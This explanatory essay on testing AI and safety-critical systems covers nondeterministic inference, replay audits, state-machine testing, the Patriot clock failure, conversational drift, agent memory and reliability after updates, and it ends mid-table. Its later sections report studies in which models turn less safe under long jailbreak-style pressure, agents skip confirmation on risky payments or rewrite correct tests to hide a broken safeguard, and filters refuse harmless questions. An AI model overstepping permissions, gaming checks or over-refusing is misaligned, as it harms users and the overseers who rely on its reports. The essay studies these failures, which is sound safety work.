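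Mixture-of-experts models add another way for requests to affect each other. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router does not choose at random, but some implementations limit how many tokens an expert can accept from one batch. If an expert has room for four tokens and five arrive, one is sent to another expert or skipped, and which one may depend on the other requests. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists this dependence as a source of variation separate from rounding. Fixing the order of addition would not remove it, and it could have larger effects than rounding because the displaced token passes through different parameters.

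The serving software can also cause variation in other ways. It may split a long prompt into pieces depending on how much capacity is free, or discard stored intermediate results and recompute them later. *Vosti* (2026) argues that determinism therefore has to hold across the whole serving system, since repeatable arithmetic does not make outputs repeatable if the software feeds it different inputs.

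### Making the arithmetic repeatable

Horace He and colleagues sent the same request 1,000 times to Qwen-3-235B, a large open model, using greedy decoding, and got 80 different completions. Suiche reports in *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* that all 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, so the count of 80 reflects how often the text diverged but doesn't measure how much the content differed.

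They then replaced the kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, with batch-invariant versions. These always add the numbers for a given request in the same order, however many other requests are in the batch. All 1,000 completions were then identical. In one speed test, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 42 seconds with the new kernels.

Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with 11 requests in progress, only one of which needs a repeatable answer. The whole batch must use the slower kernels, and the server produces 56% fewer tokens per second. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74%. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that answers take only about 1.8% longer with kernels written for one generation of GPU and a fixed set of software versions. These figures are not directly comparable, since the first two describe the output of a shared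 server and the third describes delay. But they suggest that much of the slowdown comes from general-purpose kernels and mixed traffic, and that an operator who controls the hardware and software can avoid most of it.

*CoRun* describes a faster method, in which the server keeps using fast kernels and pads its batches to a constant shape. This works because most fast kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch, provided that the batch has the same shape.

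Yuan and colleagues increase numerical precision instead of controlling the order of calculations. Running a model entirely in FP32 makes rounding errors so small that they rarely change a token, but it doubles memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, uses 34% less memory than full FP32 by storing the parameters in 16 bits and converting them to 32 bits just before each calculation. Up to 3.4% of answers still diverged, so higher precision makes differences rare but does not eliminate them.

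How hard it is for a safety engineer to get repeatable outputs depends heavily on the product. A car's perception network that always processes one image at a time, on one type of chip, doesn't share batches with other users' requests. Engineers would still have to check that its outputs are repeatable, because Schlögl and colleagues found some variation on a single platform. Karvonen and colleagues note that batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical results only while the model, the software and the type of processor stay the same. An investigator who wants to replay an incident two years later may therefore need to have kept the old hardware.

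### How much does accuracy vary?

Yuan and colleagues tested four small open models with greedy decoding on 12 server configurations, which differed in GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four) and batch size (8, 16 or 32). The least stable was a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. On 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16, or almost three problems, and zero in FP32.

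On a larger set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 point, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere in the text, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Many of the diverging answers evidently reached the same conclusion. Others may have changed from right to wrong while an equal number changed from wrong to right, which an average cannot show. Average accuracy is therefore enough for ranking models, but not for determining whether a system handles one particular dangerous case.

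Yuan and colleagues found that the probabilities varied more with smaller batches, whereas Fu and colleagues found that they varied more with larger ones. Their set-ups differ in several ways, including the number of GPUs, so it would be unwise to choose a batch size based on either study.

Yuan and colleagues also argue that numerical error distorts results when the model samples at random, but the evidence for this seems weaker. With 16 random attempts at each of the 30 problems, average accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of between 0.6 and 1.7 points across configurations. Fresh random draws alone could produce a spread of up to 2.3 points, since there are only 480 answers. Numerical error probably cancels the effect of the fixed seed, as if each configuration had used a different seed. That matters for repeating a particular run, but much less for averaging many runs.

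### Auditing a run without repeating it

An auditor may want to confirm that a recorded answer came from the approved model with the approved settings. Ordinary numerical noise can change the answer when the model is run again, so comparing the two answers can wrongly reject a genuine record. Karvonen and colleagues developed a check that allows for this noise.

The auditor feeds the recorded text to a trusted copy of the model and, at each position, checks which token the copy would have chosen next with the same seed. Because each comparison starts from the recorded text, one flipped token does not affect all the later comparisons. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. Comparing whole answers works much less well, because if exactly 98% of tokens match and mismatches are independent, only about 1 in 430 answers of 300 tokens would match in full. When a token differs, the auditor checks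 how far its score fell below that of the copy's choice. A small gap points to rounding, while a large one suggests that something else went wrong.

With this method, 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly that someone had compressed the model's parameters to 4 bits to save money. The check was less sensitive for a mixture-of-experts model when the auditor and provider used different types of GPU, because honest runs then differed so much that a small change in temperature was hard to spot.

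Such checks are needed in practice. Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault in Anthropic's service that stopped the software from picking the most likely tokens. Users who wrote in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters, and the fault went undetected for weeks. When people expect answers to vary, they can easily mistake a fault for ordinary variation.

### The case against forcing determinism

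Joshi and colleagues think that making language models deterministic is the wrong goal. A model represents a range of possible answers to each prompt, they argue, and a single fixed answer conceals that range. Self-consistency, one of their examples, has the model work through a problem several times and takes the majority answer, so it is pointless if every attempt is identical. They also argue that testing with one fixed answer per prompt underestimates danger, since a harmful reply that appears once in a thousand samples will probably never show up. And once an attacker finds a prompt that defeats a deterministic system, that prompt will work every time.

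Most of this is an argument against greedy decoding, not against repeatable arithmetic. Joshi and colleagues make this distinction early in the paper but tend to blur it in their conclusions. A server with batch-invariant kernels can still sample at temperature 1. A tester can run a prompt with a thousand different seeds, find one that produces a harmful reply, and rerun it to study what happened. Self-consistency works equally well when the seeds are recorded.

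The point about attackers is true but favours randomness only slightly. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who can retry freely has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts.

Their warning about testing is more persuasive. If a product samples at random, a test with greedy decoding examines a different system from the one people will use. Testers need to sample as the product does and repeat each prompt many times, for the reasons shown in the braking calculations. If the product decodes greedily on repeatable arithmetic, a tested prompt will always get the same reply, and the remaining danger lies in prompts that nobody tested.

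Joshi and colleagues would aim for stable frequencies of different outputs, or for stable meaning, instead of identical output. Stable frequencies are enough to estimate a failure rate but not to replay an accident, and Joshi and colleagues accept that bit-for-bit repeatability is "extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing, and certain scientific audits". *LLM-42* observes that deterministic serving is already largely limited to debugging and verification, and suggests that the overhead may be the reason. It seems sensible for a developer to have a repeatable mode for investigations even if the public service does not use it.

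### Repeatable mistakes

A repeatable system can be wrong every time, and it can give very different answers to questions that differ only slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how often current models do either. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture with no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times at the provider's default settings, so the results reflect both deliberate sampling and any numerical variation.

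The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, their average fell to 86%. The scoring is strict. If a model gets c of its six answers to a question right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. For five right answers out of six, that is 5/15, or one third. Kelly and colleagues multiply the results for the four variants, so a model that makes a single mistake in 24 attempts at a family scores 33% on it, although its ordinary accuracy is 96%.

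These figures overstate how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Individual human volunteers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the original questions correctly.

Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeatable computation could affect only the second half, and it would make a model repeat the same answer without ensuring that the answer was correct. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had little to gain from it. It got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right in all four, so nearly all of its mistakes were already repeatable. For the weakest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 83.6% and 52.6%.

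The study also counted as refusals the cases where the provider's safety filter blocked a harmless question. This happened in 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's runs, or about 52 of 3,264. All of these refusals fell in six families, where they made up roughly a third of the runs. The same basic task therefore sometimes got an answer and sometimes a refusal, although these totals do not separate the effect of rewording the question from that of repeating it.

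A model's success on one wording was surprisingly weak evidence that it would succeed on another. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on only one variant and answered the other three correctly all six times. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, which produced 78 wrong answers in 108 runs. The other three variants together produced 11 in 324. Testing only those three, however many times, would have given little reason to expect trouble with the fourth.

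## How far back can the past affect what a system does now?

Even with repeatable arithmetic and a recorded seed, a system produces the same output only if it starts from the same stored state. Controller A brakes based on the average of its last three distance readings and stores nothing older. But a radar tracker, a recurrent network or an agent that keeps notes about its users may act on something that happened hours or months earlier, even when all its parameters are frozen.

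### Testing every recent history

Suppose controller A's sensor reports distance in ten levels. There are then 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 possible windows of three readings. If a tester tries them all and A handles each one correctly, it will handle a drive of any length correctly, because every drive is made up of these windows. A de Bruijn sequence, which contains every window exactly once, fits all 1,000 into 1,002 readings. At five readings a second, the test takes less than four minutes.

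A window of ten readings has ten billion cases, which would take 63 years at the same speed. So the window has to be short as well as bounded. A frozen language model has a bounded window, its context, but the number of possible contexts is enormous. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tried to enumerate every possible conversation, allowing only two alternatives for each message. Eleven messages gave 2^11 = 2,048 conversations, which they describe as the practical limit. A conversation of 101 messages would have about 2.5 × 10^30 versions.

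### Memory without a known limit

A controller with a counter could behave exactly like A for the first million readings and then never brake again. It would pass any set of tests that each have fewer than a million readings. More generally, Vaandrager and Melse (2024) state in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that if the longest test has N inputs, a faulty system can match its specification for N inputs and differ afterwards. No finite set of black-box tests, which look only at inputs and outputs, can rule this out. The argument does not depend on randomness or learning.

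A known limit on the number of internal states makes testing conclusive again. Suppose the specification has n states and the tester knows that the product has at most m. If the two run side by side, at most n × m combinations of states can occur. Take the shortest input sequence that reveals a difference between them. It cannot pass through the same combination twice, because cutting out the loop would leave a shorter sequence that reveals the same difference. It therefore has at most n × m inputs, so a tester who tries every sequence of that length, starting from the initial state each time, will find any difference that exists.

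That would still be far too many tests. The W-method, which Chow and Vasilevskii devised independently, needs far fewer. It uses a known input sequence to reach each state of the specification, tries every short continuation from there, and then applies inputs that distinguish the states. According to *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), if a product passes and has no more states than its specification, it gives the right output on every one of the infinitely many input sequences.

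The cost rises steeply if the product may have extra states. *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022) puts the number of tests on the order of

n² · q^(e+1)

where q is the number of different inputs and e the number of extra states. With five states and ten inputs, that is about 250 tests for no extra states, 250,000 for three and 2.5 trillion for ten. A cleverer method could not avoid this growth altogether, because the extra states might work like a combination lock and cause a failure only after one particular sequence.

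Vaandrager and Melse consider it unrealistic to assume only a few extra states, since one overlooked yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. They propose assuming instead that every state lies within k inputs of a situation the tester already knows how to reach. The number of extra states this allows grows exponentially with k, and they prove that the W-method's tests already cover them, while those of three other well-known methods do not always do so. The assumption seems reasonable for ordinary programming errors, which tend to show up a step or two away from normal use, but it excludes faults that take hours of running to develop.

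Every digital system has a finite number of states, but the number of tests required can still be impractically large. Controller C stores a running estimate of its sensor's bias. If it keeps that estimate in 16 bits, the estimate has 65,536 possible values, and the formula gives a number of tests with more than 65,000 digits.

Mathematical proof has a similar limit. For a class of recurrent networks, *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) studies whether any input sequence makes a given network output 1, which could stand for an unsafe action. In general, no algorithm can answer this for every such network. The question becomes decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes with the right answer, if the inputs have a maximum length or the arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits. Real networks meet the second condition, but the algorithm may take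 too long to be useful for a large network.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air defence battery was running nearby but did not engage the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to a clock in the Patriot system, which had no learned parts.

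After the radar first detected a missile, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and processed signals only from that area. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time. The system counted the tenths of a second since it was last switched on, then converted the count to seconds in a 24-bit register. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost a little time for every tenth counted. After 100 hours the count was 3.6 million and the error was 0.3433 seconds, or less than a ten-millionth of a second per count.

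| Hours since the last restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The search area shifts by the clock error multiplied by the Scud's speed, which works out from the figures at about 2,000 metres a second. Patriot officials said that the system could not track a Scud once the search area had shifted by half or more. Data from Israel showed a shift of 20% after eight hours, so the shift would reach half after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

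The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours to avoid detection. The error did not matter when the system moved that often. The Israeli data reached the Patriot project office two weeks before the attack, but officials thought such long runs were unusual and did not work out how long the system could safely operate. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number of hours. They had already released corrected software, but it did not reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack.

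GAO also notes that the Patriot had no built-in data recorder. US commanders had portable recorders but chose not to connect them because they feared this might shut the system down. Israeli units did use them, and the data they collected revealed the problem.

### What a restart achieves and what it loses

Restarting the Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero. Restarting it every eight hours would have kept the shift below 55 metres and taken at most four and a half minutes a day. The crews of the six batteries at Dhahran could presumably have taken turns restarting.

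Restarts also help with testing. If an operator restarts a system after every N inputs, no fault can take more than N inputs to appear, so running every possible test of N inputs would be conclusive in principle, even if there are too many to run. Restarting between tests also stops one result from affecting the next, as the reliability formula (1 − p)^n requires. Ali, Sun and Zhao (2019), in *Model Learning*, describe the same practice in a neighbouring field, where algorithms reconstruct a program's state diagram by experimenting on it. The algorithms reset the program after every query to keep the queries independent.

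Unlike clearing the Patriot's clock error, restarting controller C can erase useful information, because C's stored estimate may be correct. Suppose C has learned that its sensor reads half a metre too long, and so brakes at an average reading of 11.2 metres. A restart resets the estimate to zero, and the car no longer brakes at that reading. C needs 51 readings, or about ten seconds at five a second, before the car does so again. If the owner restarts the controller every morning, the car brakes too late for a short period at the start of each day.

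A system can save only the useful part of its memory and discard the rest, but saving the bias estimate also saves any error in it. Language agents often condense a long history into a summary. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the stored record can then move steadily away from the facts, because each summary omits or alters something and the next summary builds on that version. An agent that restarts with such a summary has not returned to its initial state.

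### Memory that fades

A system may not need a restart if old influences fade on their own. Suppose each step multiplies the effect of everything already in memory by 0.9. The effect of an input from k steps ago is then proportional to 0.9^k, and less than 0.1% of it remains after 66 steps. Controller C works this way with a factor of 0.99, so an input's effect takes 688 steps to fall below 0.1%.

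The Patriot's clock had a factor of exactly 1, because each count added a tiny error and all the earlier error remained. If 1% of the accumulated error had disappeared at each count, the total could never have exceeded the error from 100 counts, and the search area would have shifted by about two centimetres.

Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, apply this idea to neural networks. Let φ be the rule that computes a network's next memory state from its present state h and an input x. The network is stable in their sense if there is a number λ below 1 such that

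‖φ(h, x) − φ(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ ‖h − h′‖

for every input x and every pair of states h and h′. In words, if two copies of the network have different memories and receive the same input, their memories become more alike. Mathematicians call such a rule a contraction.

They prove that a stable network behaves almost exactly like one that sees only the last k inputs and starts from a blank memory each time. To keep the difference in output below ε, it is enough that

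k ≥ log(L B / ((1 − λ) ε)) / log(1/λ)

where B is the largest possible input and L measures how strongly inputs affect the memory and the memory affects the output. With L and B equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.001, the window is 88 steps for λ = 0.9, 1,146 for 0.99 and 13,809 for 0.999. (The first figure is higher than 66 because it covers the combined effect of all older inputs, not the effect of one.)

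Exhaustive testing is still impractical, because there are 10^88 possible windows of 88 readings, but the theorem has practical uses. A log of the last 88 inputs is enough to reproduce an incident closely. A test that has run for 88 steps no longer depends noticeably on its starting state. The theorem also rules out a slow accumulation of error like the one in the Patriot's clock.

A small error in the output can still change a yes-or-no decision. In controller C, if the two sensors never differ by more than 2 metres, ignoring everything older than 688 steps changes the corrected distance by at most 2 millimetres. This can change the decision only when the corrected distance is within 2 millimetres of 11 metres, which an investigator can check in the log.

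#### The price of forgetting

Miller and Hardt tested how the stability constraint affects performance by training networks with and without it on four tasks. Simple recurrent networks did about equally well either way. For LSTMs, which are more elaborate and have separate memory cells, the constraint made no difference in predicting the notes of Bach chorales and almost none in labelling airline queries. It made them worse at language modelling. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, rose from 95.7 to 113.2. When the models predicted text letter by letter, the score rose from 1.4 to 1.9 bits per character, where lower is better.

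These gaps may overstate how much the constraint hurts performance, because the researchers did not retune the constrained networks, and their conditions for LSTMs are stricter than stability requires. They also found that the unconstrained language models were contracting over stretches of about 80 steps for letters and 100 for words, and they conclude that these models had little long-term memory for the constraint to remove.

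That last finding is weaker for safety purposes than it sounds, because the researchers established it only for input sequences from the dataset and memory states their search could reach. The theorem holds only if there is contraction for every input, and a dangerous failure is most likely to begin with an input unlike those in the dataset. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to impose the constraint during training and accept the loss in performance.

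Some tasks also need a long memory. Suppose a tracker processes 20 images a second and a pedestrian walks behind a parked van for five seconds. With a factor of 0.9, only 0.003% of the pedestrian's trace remains after 100 images. For half to remain, the factor must be about 0.993, but an old error then takes 50 seconds to shrink below 0.1% of its original size. A designer cannot make the tracker retain the pedestrian and quickly discard a false detection unless something other than age distinguishes the two.

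### A stability criterion that permits drift

Ullrich and colleagues propose a test of stability for any learned system with memory. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is zero only if they are identical. Let D(t) be the divergence between the system's input-output relation at time t and the same relation one step earlier. The system is stable if

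D(t+1) − D(t) ≤ 0

at all times except those at which outside circumstances change. For an object tracker, such a change might be a new object coming into view.

A system meets the criterion as long as successive changes do not grow. Consider a system whose output follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises by 0.1 at every step. The KL divergence between two bell curves of equal width whose means differ by d standard deviations is d²/2, so D(t) is 0.005 at every step. Because D(t) stays constant, the system meets the criterion, even though its mean moves by 100 standard deviations over 1,000 steps.

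Requiring D(t) to fall at every step would not be enough either. If the mean moves by 1 standard deviation, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, the divergence keeps falling but the total distance grows without limit, though slowly, reaching only about 14 standard deviations after a million steps. The requirement would also rule out some harmless systems, such as one whose mean moves back and forth by 0.01 at one step and 0.02 at the next.

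The problem seems to come from how Ullrich and colleagues adapt Lyapunov's method from control theory. In that method, an engineer finds a quantity that is zero at the desired resting point, positive everywhere else, and never increases, so it measures how far the system is from where it should be. Their criterion instead uses the divergence between successive steps, which measures how fast the system is moving and is zero wherever the system stands still.

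One fix is to compare the system with a fixed reference, such as its behaviour when assessors approved it. In the example, the divergence from the starting point is 0.005t², so it would exceed a limit of 0.5 just after the tenth step. Another is to require each change to be at most a fixed fraction of the one before, as in a contraction. If the first change is 0.1 and the fraction is 0.9, the mean can never move by more than 1 in total.

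### Does a long conversation change a language model's behaviour?

Nobody has shown that the influence of old text on a language model shrinks by a fixed factor, and several experiments suggest that it can build up. Salmani and Lewis gave three open models two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pressing, and a separate classifier judged each reply. At first, 85% to 100% of replies were safe, depending on the model and the request. By the eleventh message the range was 38% to 61%, and by the 101st it was 15% to 44%.

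The simulated user's messages became less openly harmful as the conversations went on, yet the replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the models were responding to the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. They add that the classifier may have missed harmful intent in indirect wording. The study shows that a safe first reply is poor evidence that the fiftieth will be safe, but it used only two requests and one classifier, so the percentages may not carry over to other requests.

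A model's answers can also change for reasons other than persistent pressure. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after a task. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its answers and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions after just reading long political texts. Choices of action, such as which software tool to use, also shifted. In one-sided persuasion, stated answers shifted early and then levelled off, while choices of action kept shifting as the conversation grew longer. A tester who only asks for a model's opinion after a few rounds could therefore miss much of the effect.

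#### The latest message or the whole history?

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers evidence that the past has a shorter-lived effect. The paper measures the internal activity of three open models along a line that runs from their usual helpful-assistant character to characters such as hermits and ghosts. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when discussing coding or writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The paper concludes that a model's position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on its previous position.

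Testing single messages is still not enough, because users write their messages in response to what came before, and earlier turns can affect the model through them. Another experiment in the same paper found a direct effect. One of the models first played a role and answered an innocent question, then received a harmful request. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second answer was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The paper proposes activation capping, which keeps the position from falling below a set value while the model writes, so at least this quantity stays within a limit however long the conversation lasts.

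#### Settling down in the wrong place

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that drift levels off. They measured how far three small or medium-sized models diverged from a stronger one, GPT-4.1, over eight to ten turns. The divergence fluctuated around a different level for each model. They describe it with an equation much like the one for fading memory, in which a restoring force pulls the model back after each disturbance. Reminding a model of its goal lowered the level, in one case from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6.

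The evidence for the restoring force is weak. Dongre and colleagues infer the force because large divergences tended to be followed by decreases, but in a series of ten points that pattern often appears even in a random walk, which has no restoring force. The evidence for the effect of the reminders is more convincing because it comes from a direct comparison.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies settled into a style and content characteristic of that model, and repeat runs with other random seeds ended with similar replies. When two different models debated, each became more like the other, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

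So behaviour may well stay within limits in a long conversation, at least for the few dozen turns that anyone has measured. That is better than unlimited drift, but behaviour within those limits can still be unsafe. In Ko and Geiping's debates, the limits also depended on the partner, so a developer who tests an agent against copies of itself learns little about how it will behave with another company's agent.

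### Notes that outlast the conversation

Ending a conversation works as a restart for a model without long-term memory. But many agents now write notes for themselves and read them at the start of later sessions. A note keeps the same wording until someone edits or deletes it, so until then its factor is 1, like that of the Patriot's clock.

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one harmless note can affect an agent's behaviour in a later session. Agents carried out 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it in one of six ways not to keep asking, and the agent finished the chore and wrote a note. The researchers then loaded that note into a new session with a simulated high-stakes task, such as a large payment to an unverified account, and counted how often the agent acted without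 the necessary check.

| What the agent had from the earlier session | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | under 1% | under 1% |
| Its own note | 66–81% | 35–58% |

The ranges cover four sets of scenarios. The chores all involved coding, but the notes were about as harmful in everyday tasks as in coding ones.

Agents given the full transcript of the earlier session instead of a note took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of cases, so part of the problem is how the notes are written. A user who says "no need to check with me" during a clean-up has given permission for that clean-up only. If the agent records "do not ask for confirmation", the note omits that limit, and an agent that follows it will skip confirmation everywhere. Of 599 notes that the researchers rated, 93% were broader than the user's instruction. The rest of the problem is how agents interpret what they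 read, since they applied permissions too widely even when a transcript preserved the original circumstances. On tasks where the agent worked through a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed, transcripts did about as much harm as notes.

The effect also occurs outside permissions. In another experiment, agents repaired outdated software tests, which was the right thing to do, and wrote notes on the procedure. They then encountered correct tests that were failing because a safeguard was broken. In 82% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 with its notes altered the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with transcripts. For two of the models, notes from a single repair session raised the rate above 50%.

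More capable models were not consistently safer. On a benchmark whose tests can be passed only by violating the specification, notes raised the cheating rate of Claude Opus 4.8 from 29% to 74% but barely changed that of the stronger Claude Fable 5 (18% and 19%). Liang and colleagues tested mostly one family of models and designed the permission scenarios to bring out harmful behaviour, so the rates do not measure how often such failures occur in ordinary use. The comparison with memory-free sessions is still sound, because only the memory differed.

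A developer who tested the agent only in fresh sessions would have recorded an unsafe-action rate below 1% for a product that exceeds 50% with one note in its memory. Reading the notes is not a sufficient check either, because ratings of a note's breadth did not reliably predict how much harm it did. The simplest remedy is again a kind of restart, in which the agent does high-stakes tasks without loading its notes. This would have lost nothing useful in these scenarios, since the right action never depended on memory. A real product, however, would need a way to identify high-stakes tasks before the agent begins them, and users would have to repeat any stored instruction that does apply.

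## What is test evidence worth after the system has changed?

The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts a record of safe use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. By that rule, the record of a brake that has handled a million demands no longer counts once the manufacturer changes one line of code or winter changes the operating conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest that this may be too "Draconian". Small changes can make a system far less reliable, but they rarely do, so the old record should still count as some evidence. How much is hard to work out, and depends on whether the surroundings changed, the developer released an update, or the system changed itself by learning.

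### Drift around a frozen model

If only the surroundings change, old tests of a frozen model remain correct for the kinds of input they covered. What goes out of date is the mix. Suppose demands fall into types, type i makes up a share t(i) of all demands, and the model fails on a fraction q(i) of them. The overall failure probability is then

p = Σ t(i) · q(i)

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails on 1 in 100,000 demands in clear weather and 1 in 1,000 in fog. If 1% of demands occur in fog, it fails about 2 times in 100,000 overall. If 10% do, it fails about 11 times in 100,000, although the detector hasn't changed. A tester can quickly recalculate the overall rate if they kept separate results for fog and clear weather, but otherwise has to start testing again.

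The recalculation assumes that each q(i) stays constant. It won't if this year's fog is thicker than last year's, and a kind of vehicle that did not exist during testing has no q(i). Ice, as in the earlier braking example, can raise q(i) even when the model's outputs stay the same.

A system's accuracy near the edge of its tested range may also give little warning of a large drop beyond it. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, trained a small network for the US Navy on 80 images of digits rotated by up to 10 degrees. It classified every test image correctly at 10 to 20 degrees, just beyond its training range. At 90 to 120 degrees it classified 22% correctly, where random guessing would score about 10%. This is a toy problem, and real scenes are rarely rotated that far.

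Goodman and colleagues also let a group of such networks retrain on the incoming images. Retraining helped considerably when the rotation changed slowly but made little difference when it changed quickly. The labels are a bit puzzling, since the "quick" trials moved 10 degrees per step and the "slow" ones between 5 and 20. Each result also averages only three runs. Still, the experiment gives engineers a reason to let a model keep learning when its surroundings change slowly.

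### Replacing a system with one thought to be better

An update normally comes with an argument that the new version is better. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out what such an argument is worth. They assume that the new system does the same job in the same environment as the old one, and that test demands are independent and typical of real use.

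Start with the easiest case, in which the assessor knows the old system's failure probability per demand, p_A, and has confidence c that the new system is no worse. The new system's expected failure probability is then at most

c · p_A + (1 − c)

The formula gives a worst-case bound. It assumes that the new system fails as often as the old one if it is no worse, and fails every time if it is worse. With p_A at 1 in 1,000 and c at 90%, the bound is 10.1%, about a hundred times the old system's failure rate.

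Nobody would believe that figure for long, because a system that always fails gives itself away on the first test. Suppose the new system passes n tests without failure. Write α for the assessor's doubt that the old system really is as good as p_A, and let M = c − α (assuming c is larger). The bound becomes the largest value, over every z above p_A, of

[M · p_A · (1 − p_A)^n + (1 − M) · z · (1 − z)^n] / [M · (1 − p_A)^n + (1 − M) · (1 − z)^n]

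Here z is the failure probability of a new system that has turned out badly. A large z makes for a dangerous system but one that rarely survives the tests, so the worst z shrinks as tests accumulate. For p_A = 1 in 1,000, c = 90% and α = 1%, Littlewood and colleagues get these bounds:

| Tests passed by the new system | Worst-case expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% |
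| 1,000 | 0.104% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% |

The first ten tests account for most of the reduction in the bound. It then settles at 0.1%, the old system's figure, and further testing cannot lower it. The assessor has said only that the old system fails at most 1 time in 1,000, so the worst case is always that it fails exactly that often and the new system fails just as often. This limit disappears if there is reason to think the old system might have no faults, but that is hardly plausible for a neural network.

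Littlewood and colleagues prove that taking one's belief about the old system as the starting belief about the new one is optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is better. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 failure-free tests of the new system, this approach gives an expected failure probability of 0.9 in 100,000, while the true worst case is 2.6 in 100,000. The gap arises because the improvement may have repaired only the worst faults, leaving a system just good enough to pass the tests. A partly repaired bad system is more likely to pass than an unrepaired one, so passing is weaker evidence that the new system is good.

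### When a good record lowers confidence

The same mathematics applies when the system stays fixed and its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through a winter and now faces summer in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. The assessor wants to claim that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, and begins with three beliefs:

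- With 80% probability, the winter failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
- With 80% probability, the summer rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
- With 90% probability, the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate.

Conservative Bayesian inference then takes every prior probability distribution that fits these beliefs and updates it on n_A winter scenarios and n_B summer scenarios, all failure-free. The update weights each possible pair of failure rates, x_A and x_B, by (1 − x_A)^n_A · (1 − x_B)^n_B. The method gives the lowest confidence in the claim across all the updated distributions.

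The paper reports that, with 200 summer scenarios already passed, 1,000 winter scenarios raise the guaranteed confidence from about 84% to 90%. It also estimates that 1,000 winter scenarios are worth about 120 summer ones as evidence. Winter scenarios would be expected to count for much less, but the confidence figures look too high. The following distribution satisfies all three beliefs and gives lower figures.

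| Prior probability | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate | Is the summer claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
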